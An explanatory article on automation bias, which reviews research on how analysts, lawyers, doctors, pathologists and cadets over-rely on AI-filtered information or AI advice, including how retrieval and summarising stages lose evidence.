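# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI-filtered information in expert analysis

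## What are automation bias and AI-filtered information?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour the output of an automated system and to give too little weight to other evidence, including one's own judgement. Much of the early research on it concerned cockpits and control rooms, where people supervised computers that monitored the instruments. The problem now also affects people who work with documents. Intelligence analysts, lawyers, doctors and researchers increasingly start from AI-filtered information, which is material that an AI system has selected, ordered or condensed before the expert sees it. For example, a search tool may put twenty reports out of forty thousand at the top of a list, and a chatbot may condense those twenty into a single paragraph that the expert then reasons from.

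Complacency means failing to monitor a system closely enough because it usually works. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or using it with less checking than its error rate calls for. Under-reliance means rejecting the output when it is right. Over-reliance can occur without bias, as when a doctor accepts a tool's wrong reading because she has no time to look at the scan. Heavy reliance can be sensible if the tool rarely fails and the stakes are low.

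Researchers divide the errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong output, as when a driver follows the satnav into a street despite a sign at the corner marking it as closed. An omission error is missing something because the system did not point it out, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. Unlike the driver, who could have compared the satnav's instruction with the sign, the writer had no output to check.

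### Where the idea came from

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem underlying automation bias before the term was in use. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who try to remove the human operator from an industrial process still leave the operator whatever they cannot think how to automate. This may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for doing them. The operator monitors whether the system is running correctly and, if it is not, takes over or calls someone more experienced. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her first irony, that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the human contribution becomes. An unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover, yet automation removes the daily practice that keeps an operator skilled. A junior lawyer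 who checks a machine's selection of documents without ever having sorted such documents herself is in much the same position.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined terms for problems in how people use automation. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), equated the opposite problem, "disuse", with under-use and noted that operators often show both. Parasuraman and Riley thought that trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, but that large individual differences make it hard to predict who will.

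### The simulated-flight experiments

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, made the idea measurable. Their best-known experiment, published with Burdick in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the experiment had 80 student volunteers in two groups. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, fully describes a study with the same design, almost certainly the same experiment.

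Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. The student had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events on the screen and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. They then made the aid fail twelve times. It gave no message for six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

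The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for the unaided students. Their accuracy rates were about 59% and 97%, respectively (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which does not fit her own average). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. One student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

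On average, these students estimated the aid's reliability in announcing events at 81%, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating the aid cannot explain what they did. But students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

The aid also helped, and how much it helped matters when judging such tools. The table gives the average number of correct responses. Its middle row is calculated by subtraction from the figures Skitka reports.

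| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, unaided students outperformed those with the aid. The figures in the NASA report support this only for the events on which the aid failed; across all events, students with the aid did better. At these rates, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on about one event in five. This threshold is rough, because people would presumably rely less on a less reliable aid. It also treats all events as equally important, as the experiment did, but in analysis they seldom are. A tool may handle hundreds of routine documents well and miss the one that would overturn the assessment.

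A second experiment in Skitka's report tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students during training that they must verify. Only training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them helped, by reducing commission errors. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the other students.

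All of these results come from undergraduates who earned course credit for a task using a joystick and buttons, so they cannot settle how trained professionals use advice in their own field. Later experiments on experts test that directly. The results do show that people can follow a fallible system when accurate instruments on the same screen contradict it, even after a plain warning.

### Why people stop looking

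The most influential explanation is about attention. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects, and proposed one model for both. In their model, a task seems covered when a system that has worked reliably is handling it, so a person with several tasks and limited attention shifts that attention to the tasks nothing else covers. This usually does no harm, which strengthens the habit, but it means the person is attending to something else when the system fails.

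Omission errors fit this account easily. Commission errors need a little more explanation, since the wrong instruction itself draws attention to the event. Skitka distinguished two ways people make commission errors. They either act without looking at the other instruments, or see contrary evidence there and give it too little weight. Only the first depends on where the person looks, so the second is harder to fix by redesigning a screen.

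Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and simple practice did not remove it. Competing tasks are probably not necessary for automation bias, however, because the evidence from medicine includes studies of radiologists whose single task was reading images with computer-aided detection. An analyst whose only task is reading a list of search results could therefore be susceptible too.

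Alberdi (2009) objected to using "complacency" as an all-purpose explanation. When people fail to react because a computerised tool gives no alert, the failure may come from more complicated reasoning under uncertainty, and may depend on the particular case, the operator's skill and the tool's design. Such a failure can be reasonable. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a collection of 10,000 matter to a case, and that a tool flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It leaves 8,650 documents unflagged, of which 100 matter, or roughly one in 86 (specialists call this share elusion). A reader who skips the unflagged documents is following sensible odds, but she misses 100 that matter. Whether she relied too much on the tool depends on how much harm a miss does and how much effort a check would have taken, and a count of her errors doesn't measure either.

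### Automation bias with AI tools

Most of this work predates chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis written with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that automation bias persists with the newer tools. It defines the bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It cites evidence from medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions. It also cites a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the model suggested.

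Bengio and colleagues highlight a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they had more favourable attitudes to AI. The effect of effort is consistent with the attention account, but the effect of attitude is somewhat harder to reconcile with Skitka's students, who underrated their aid and followed it anyway. Annotation is very different from writing an intelligence assessment or a legal opinion, so the experiment is better evidence that these influences exist than of how strong they are among experts.

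The report also describes a clinical study that supports Bainbridge's worry about lost practice. Clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of working with AI support. Bengio and colleagues treat this research as being at an early stage. The size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. Researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems, and few studies follow users over long periods. The report mentions "reliance drills", which organisations can use to monitor staff for over-reliance, and cautions that how well measures against these risks work depends heavily on context.

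### From a body of documents to a conclusion

In the flight simulator, students who doubted the aid could check it against the gauges, which stayed on the screen. A reader of filtered information usually can't make such a check. The evidence that would contradict the tool may be in documents the tool has hidden, and the software can lose that evidence at several points. An analyst might, for example, want to know whether a shipping company has been evading sanctions.

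Information is first filtered at collection, when somebody decides what goes into the database. Paper port records may be left out or stored as scans that the software cannot read, and no later step can recover them. Search then matches the analyst's question against the collection, by its words or by a numerical representation of its meaning. The match may fail if the company traded under an earlier name, or if its managers wrote about "the usual customer". The results also depend on how the question is worded. A query for evidence of evasion will tend to return documents that discuss evasion and miss the routine invoices that would show the trade was lawful.

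Ranking orders the matches by estimated relevance. The software estimates relevance from features it can measure, so a long article that names the company thirty times may rank above the one-line customs entry that settles the question. The analyst may then stop reading after the second page of results, or the software may pass only the top twenty documents to a language model. Documents below the cut-off have no influence on the conclusion.

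A summary condenses the documents that remain. It can drop a qualification, such as a note that a claim rests on one informant, or present two newspaper stories as independent when both copied the same press release. It can also contain a statement that appears in none of the documents. Finally, an assistant, an AI system that replies in its own words, gives an answer that may express more confidence than the documents justify, cite a document that does not support it, or address a slightly different question from the one the analyst asked. Many assistants search, rank and apply the cut-off within seconds and out of view, so the analyst sees only the final answer.

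Precision and recall measure how well a search or a cut-off has done. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the tool returned. For example, suppose a tool ranks ten documents, four of which are relevant, and the relevant ones come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th. An analyst who reads the top five finds three of the four relevant documents, so precision is 3/5, or 60%, and recall is 3/4, or 75%. Stopping after two would raise precision to 100% but lower recall to 50%. Reading the top eight would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 50%.

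The analyst can work out precision by reading the five documents and counting the useless ones, but this doesn't tell her the recall, which also depends on the document in eighth place that she has not opened. A list with high precision can therefore look excellent even when it is missing half of the relevant documents.

Losses at successive stages also multiply. Suppose that collection captures 90% of all relevant documents, search finds 80% of those, 75% of the documents found rank above the cut-off, and the summary reflects 80% of what remains. Only about 43% of the relevant documents then influence the answer, even though no stage loses more than 25% of what reaches it.

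## How do analysts and other experts use AI to find and condense information?

Software can lose evidence at much the same stages in every profession, but experts in different fields delegate different stages to it. An intelligence analyst may use it to search and summarise, a lawyer in a large lawsuit may use it to choose which documents nobody will read, and a social scientist may use it to write the program that turns a dataset into a table.

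Analysts and other experts use these tools mainly because they have too much to read. Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021) found in *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis*, a study for the US Air Force, that both the collection of intelligence and the demand for it had grown over two decades, while routine tasks often kept analysts from larger strategic questions. Anyone who cannot read everything already depends on a filter, such as a keyword search or a habit of opening familiar sources first. These filters also miss a lot, and experienced searchers can badly overestimate how much they have found.

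The fair comparison is therefore between what an analyst finds with the tool and what she would find without it in the same time. Suppose 100 reports out of 40,000 matter and she has time to read 200. If a keyword search includes 40 of the important reports in her 200 and an AI search includes 70, the AI search is better, although she still misses 30. The answer might change if those 30 had something in common, such as all coming from a region whose language the tool handles badly.

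### Intelligence analysis

All-source analysts combine secret reports, intercepted communications, satellite images and public material into an assessment for a decision-maker. In *ai and expertise*, an article published by the CIA, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations, so they delegate to an intelligence service the work of watching and interpreting them. An analyst who uses a tool to choose which reports she reads delegates part of that work again, and the policymaker then depends on a selection that neither of them made.

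*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of what British analysts wanted from AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the study from CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. The participants wanted AI mainly for triage (a first sort of material by likely relevance) and for summarising long texts or many sources at once. They also thought it could compare sources and check secret reporting against public material, which analysts often lacked the time to use fully.

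Hughes and colleagues argued that refusing to use such tools could breach professional standards, because UK intelligence assessment is supposed to be comprehensive. They cited a 2019 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI support with tasks such as transcription and research could save an analyst more than 45 days a year. But they also warned that checking AI output by hand could use up the time saved, and that a tool tuned too closely to familiar data might keep "searching for a needle in the same haystack". A tool may therefore scan far more documents than an analyst could and still give her a less varied selection than she would have picked herself.

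The researchers also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to fictitious AI-derived intelligence about election security. The officials scrutinised it much more closely than they would other intelligence, and they trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. In real use they might know less about the tool's part in an assessment, since participants in the research generally thought that a finished assessment would seldom need to do more than state that AI had been used. Hughes and colleagues proposed giving analysts measures such as error rates, precision and recall, which the analysts would reduce to a single rating of statistical confidence. One rating is easier to use, but a minister could not tell from it whether the doubt was about errors in the tool's findings or about things it had missed.

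*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, examines how the US Department of the Air Force could use AI to combine information from several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. Warren and colleagues concluded that analysts can anticipate many of a system's errors if they understand the limits of its training data. They advised the department to be selective about new tools, because staff were tired of them, and to prefer tools that fit existing workflows. They also recommended planning for the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned of, perhaps by building datasets that train analysts to recognise useful material for themselves.

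In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency plans to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The planned tasks include drafting assessments, verifying findings and identifying trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The same article reports that the agency had tested 300 AI projects over the previous year, though that figure does not show how many analysts use AI every day. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe,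 has since argued that the CIA cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists.

Ellis stressed that humans would continue to make the important decisions. But someone who bases a decision on an AI-written draft may never see the reports that the draft left out. Having the same assistant verify the draft would not necessarily help, because an assistant that checks a draft against its own search results cannot detect a report that the search missed. Drafting also involves forming hypotheses and weighing rival interpretations, which an article in a CIA journal (2026) describes as central to analysts' work.

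### The Bundeswehr University experiment

Few experiments have tested such tools on a realistic intelligence task. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports one run at the German armed forces' university in Munich. The researchers randomly assigned 30 soldiers, aged 20 to 33 and from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies, to use an AI tool or join a control group. One person was excluded because of a technical problem, leaving 14 with the tool and 15 in the control group.

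The tool, deepCOM, used a large language model to answer questions directly and list its sources. It also summarised each paragraph of an article in one sentence and labelled the people, places, organisations and times in the text. The control group used the same interface with these functions switched off, but could still search by keyword and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary. The experiment therefore compared AI search with ordinary search, not with unaided reading.

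Both groups worked from 50 news articles. About a third had directly useful information on the April 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third concerned something else. All contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a keyword search on those terms could not separate them. Participants had 25 minutes to answer factual and analytical questions in their own words, citing at least one source for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various propositions were and how confident they felt.

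Seven military intelligence experts, who averaged 21.5 years as soldiers, did the same task without the AI functions or a time limit, and their answers set the standard for scoring. The AI group averaged 18.2 points and the control group 11.5. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the tool had no effect (p = 0.007). The table shows the scores for each task, with percentage gains calculated from the published averages.

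| Task | Kind of answer | With AI | Control | Gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, factual | 3.57 | 2.47 | 45% | 0.002 |
| 2 | Longer, argumentative | 2.50 | 2.20 | 14% | 0.365 |
| 3 | Short, factual | 3.57 | 2.13 | 67% | <0.001 |
| 4 | Factual, more complex | 2.14 | 1.40 | 53% | 0.061 |
| 5 | Longer, argumentative | 1.71 | 1.00 | 71% | 0.219 |
| 6, first part | Factual, more complex | 3.21 | 1.40 | 130% | 0.053 |
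| 6, second part | Longer, argumentative | 1.50 | 0.87 | 73% | 0.378 |

Nitzl and colleagues concluded that the tool mainly helps with direct factual questions and that its benefit shrinks as the material becomes more complex and ambiguous. This is plausible, but their results support it only weakly. Gains on two of the three argumentative tasks were proportionally as large as gains on the short factual tasks, but were not statistically significant because scores on those argumentative tasks varied widely and the groups were small. Many participants were also running out of time by the later tasks, which makes the tasks harder to compare.

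The AI group's probability ratings were somewhat closer to the experts' ratings, differing by an average of 0.85 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.04 for the control group (p = 0.047). The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence, which is mildly reassuring, though the time pressure may have lowered confidence in both groups.

The experiment did not measure whether AI saved time, because both groups had the same 30 minutes. The AI group thought it would speed up analysis, rating this at 3.9 out of 5 on average. Nitzl and colleagues also suggest that AI saved time, since the experts took an average of 3 hours 49 minutes. The comparison doesn't show this, because the experts had no time limit and the control group also finished in 30 minutes without AI.

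The AI search answered two trick questions wrongly because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. One asked which other nations had joined the US air strike that followed the gas attack, when none had. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without any release of poison gas, when the articles gave none. The AI group still outscored the control group on all but one question in this part, so it presumably did better on at least one of the trick questions. Errors in the labelling were easier to spot, and three participants gave up on the labels after seeing mistakes such as people marked as places.

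The developers first let the model summarize articles in its own words, but it added too much outside knowledge from its training. They switched to a method that mainly cut parts of sentences, which Nitzl and colleagues found more robust. Participants liked the summaries best of the three functions, but the experiment tested all three together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The study had 29 participants, so the size of the overall benefit is also uncertain. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is about 2 to 12 points, so the tool might help only slightly or double the control group's score. The participants were students working on one scenario, and 50 articles are few enough to search by keyword in reasonable time. AI search may help more with thousands of reports, as the researchers expect, but users would then be less able to notice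 what it missed. One of the four authors worked at the German AI company Aleph Alpha, although the paper declares no conflict of interest.

### Legal document review and research

In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents it holds, which can mean sorting millions of emails and files. Lawyers can use ranking software to do this, a practice called technology-assisted review. They begin by marking some documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns which words and other features distinguish the two groups, then ranks the remaining documents. Lawyers read from the top of the list, and in many systems each new decision updates the ranking. When relevant documents become rare, the team stops reading and sets the rest aside, often after checking a sample of them. In a newer version, a lawyer writes a description of what counts as relevant, and a language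 model uses it to label each document.

Lawyers still read many of the documents that the software ranks near the top, and they usually take extra care over confidential communications between lawyer and client, which they may be entitled to withhold. The software mainly saves them from reading the documents at the bottom. Its mistakes in ranking those documents can follow a pattern. If the lawyers trained it on long emails, for example, it may give a low rank to a spreadsheet that contains the decisive figures but hardly any words.

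Legal research starts from a question rather than a fixed set of documents. A lawyer might ask whether a tenant can end a lease early after a flood. A conventional database returns a list of cases and statutes, whereas an AI assistant searches similar material and writes an answer with citations. The lawyer still has to read the cited cases to know whether they support the answer, but reading them will not reveal a later decision that the assistant failed to retrieve. Law firms used software to rank documents in large cases well before chatbots existed, so many lawyers have more experience with software that selects documents than with software that writes answers.

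### Systematic reviews in medicine

In a systematic review, reviewers try to find every study that bears on a medical question, using a method they set out in advance. They search several databases with long combinations of terms, screen the titles and abstracts, read the full text of the studies that pass, and extract the results. They may then pool those results into one estimate of, say, how well a drug works. Usually two people screen each abstract independently so that one can catch what the other misses.

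AI tools most often help with screening. As in legal review, the software learns from the reviewers' early decisions and moves the studies most likely to be relevant to the top. At one minute per abstract, two reviewers would need 200 hours between them to each read 6,000 abstracts. If the ranking lets both stop after 2,400, they save 120 hours, but nobody reads the other 3,600. If a missed study's results differ from the rest, the pooled estimate may mislead doctors who rely on it.

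Language models can also screen abstracts against written criteria and extract details such as the number of patients in a trial. Some teams may use a model in place of the second reviewer. This preserves the value of a second opinion only if the human decides before seeing the model's answer and the two do not tend to miss the same studies. Reviewers still read the full text of the studies they include, so they have a good chance of catching a wrong patient number but much less chance of catching a wrongly excluded trial.

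### Quantitative social science

Quantitative social scientists also select and condense information, though they mostly work with datasets. They decide which records to keep and how to define each variable, then fit a statistical model that reduces thousands of observations to a few numbers. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own, can take over much of this work. The researcher still reads the resulting tables and can read the code. For example, an agent might clean a household survey by deleting every record without an income figure. If poorer households skip that question more often, the results will describe a richer population than the survey did, but the final table may look normal.

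The AI company Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had ever used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week (*Coding agents in the social sciences*, 2026). The 20% figure covers only command-line tools, so it leaves out researchers who used agents solely through desktop apps. Regular use of coding agents ranged from 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists to 4% of education researchers. Doctoral students and postdocs were more than twice as likely as tenured professors to use coding agents.

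The social scientists in the survey used AI most often to write code for data analysis. Among those who used AI, 97% of researchers with coding agents and 77% of the others had it generate code. Editing prose was the next most common use, followed by getting advice on methods and background on earlier research. Only about a third had used AI to draft prose.

Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, recruited respondents for a study that offered access to Claude accounts. Of the respondents who used coding agents, 86% used Claude Code. Anthropic expects that respondents used AI more, and were more optimistic about it, than people who ignored the invitation, although they resembled an earlier sample that had received a more general invitation. The adoption figures are probably too high for social scientists as a whole in early 2026, but use may well have grown since.

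Users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, but they had not submitted more new papers to journals. Anthropic cautions that early adopters may already have been more productive, and that journal submissions may take longer to appear. Among respondents, 88% leaned towards the view that AI makes social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers, but 70% were less optimistic about its effect on social science as a whole. Anthropic counted projects and papers without assessing their quality, so the survey cannot show whether the extra papers rest on sound analysis.

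## Do experts follow AI advice when it is wrong?

Experts sometimes follow wrong AI advice, even on questions they would have answered correctly alone. In some experiments this happens in a few per cent of all judgements. In another, wrong advice cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from about 80% to about 20%. The results differ because of the tasks, the people and how researchers measure the effect. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, partly because researchers can usually check a reading of a scan against a correct answer, which they often can't do with an intelligence assessment.

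### How researchers measure the effect

In the most common study design, an expert judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice and then judges the same case again. Researchers compare both answers with the correct one. They count a change from wrong to right as a benefit of the advice, and a change from right to wrong after wrong advice as automation bias.

Advice can raise average accuracy and still produce automation bias, as in Skitka's flight experiment. Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and an AI tool is right about 85 of them. The numbers in the table are invented.

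| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Scans | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 23 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 7 | 0 |
| All scans | | 100 | 81 |

Her accuracy rises from 70% to 81% because she corrects 15 mistakes and gives up only four right answers. Those four are 4% of all the scans, but half of the eight on which she was right at first and the AI was wrong. The same behaviour therefore looks like rare automation bias if a researcher reports the 4% and common automation bias if he reports the 50%. She also rejects right advice on eight of the 23 scans that she first got wrong and the AI got right, so she both over-relies and under-relies on the same tool. If she accepted every suggestion, she would score 85%, which would be the better policy if all mistakes did equal harm.

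The weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that people sometimes change their answers on a second look without any advice, especially in borderline cases. A careful experiment therefore also needs a group that judges twice without AI. Other researchers skip the first judgement and compare accuracy on cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice. This shows how much accuracy depends on whether the advice is right, but not what each expert would have concluded alone.

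### Radiologists

Dratsch and colleagues tested how right and wrong advice affected 27 radiologists. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

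| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three experience groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half the images when the suggestions were wrong. Some of this drop may be because the right suggestions helped, since the comparison is not with radiologists reading alone.

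In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 23.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% without AI. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. Readers who abandoned the "unremarkable" rating had become more suspicious, but they had not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm.

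These experiments tested commission errors, but people working from a filtered list are at least as exposed to omission errors. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors, so the size of the fall may not carry over to ordinary screening. However, these readers could see the whole image, unlike someone who sees only what a tool has selected.

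### Pathologists and the pull of a number

Advice can also influence an expert who does not adopt it. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. Psychologists call the pull of an earlier number on a later judgement anchoring. One way to measure it is the weight of advice, the distance the person moved divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

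weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In this case the weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. People give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, although 0.5 would generally be rational if the advice is well-intentioned and independent of their own estimate. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove bias. It would be worrying if someone weighted bad advice nearly as heavily as good advice.

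*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias and anchoring in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later when they could also see estimates from a working AI model. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

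In 560 judgements made with AI, the experts switched sides of the 25% threshold to agree with the model 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, an automation bias rate of about 7% (38/560). The rate must be higher among the judgements where the model was wrong, because the 560 also include those where it was right.

The experts' estimates were still closer to the truth with AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But experts who moved their estimates across the line to agree with the model were wrong more often than right. For a patient near the line, this may matter more than the lower average error, because it affects whether the sample is judged suitable for the test.

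The experts made 19 of the 38 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. It may have made the bias more severe, because the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. However, 19 cases in each condition are too few for much confidence.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Experts gave less weight to poor AI estimates than to good ones, but they did not ignore the poor ones.

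These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group made the second estimate without AI. A pathologist whose first estimate was much too low would probably make a more accurate second estimate even without seeing the AI's, and that would bring her closer to any reasonably accurate AI estimate. Ordinary variation could also move a borderline estimate across the 25% threshold. The comparison of time pressure has the same problem, because hurried first estimates were less accurate and left more room for correction.

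### Military cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the automation bias curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task with advice from an AI or a human. Results across levels of AI experience resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

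Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Their main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to check the advice.

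Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9.0% of these trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. The figures rose to 18.2% and 8.3% when Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, skill at the task and AI background. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, while the public switched at almost the same rate either way.

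Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets also all came from one selective institution, and got 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. Adjusting for skill helps but cannot remove every difference between the groups. Cadets are also not yet officers, so the result is weak evidence of how an officer with 20 years' service would behave.

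The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis appears to count people who were right at first and kept their answer as having rejected correct advice. Participants in the public sample each took five easier rounds, about 45% of them with AI advice, which would make roughly 1,580 trials. The analysis has 1,592, so it appears to include nearly all of them, even those in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice.

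### Doctors and language models

A language model usually gives reasons with its answer, which could help a doctor spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. The most direct test, which Sánchez describes, is a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group could consult unmodified suggestions from a language model. The other could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of six written cases. This second group reasoned less accurately. The training therefore did not make the doctors immune to the errors, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every participant had taken the course.

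Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that, in a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Trials without planted errors show how willing doctors are to take AI advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions, consulted GPT-4 after each one and could then change their answers. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. These averages combine harmful changes with helpful ones, so they cannot show how much automation bias occurred.

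Comparing doctors' answers before and after they see AI advice can miss harm when the advice confirms a mistake. On one question, only 12% of the doctors initially chose the correct answer, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days. GPT-4's prepared answer in 2023 was correct, but when Goh and colleagues repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. A doctor who had already chosen the stress test would have had no reason to change her answer after receiving that advice, so a count of changed answers would have missed the harm.

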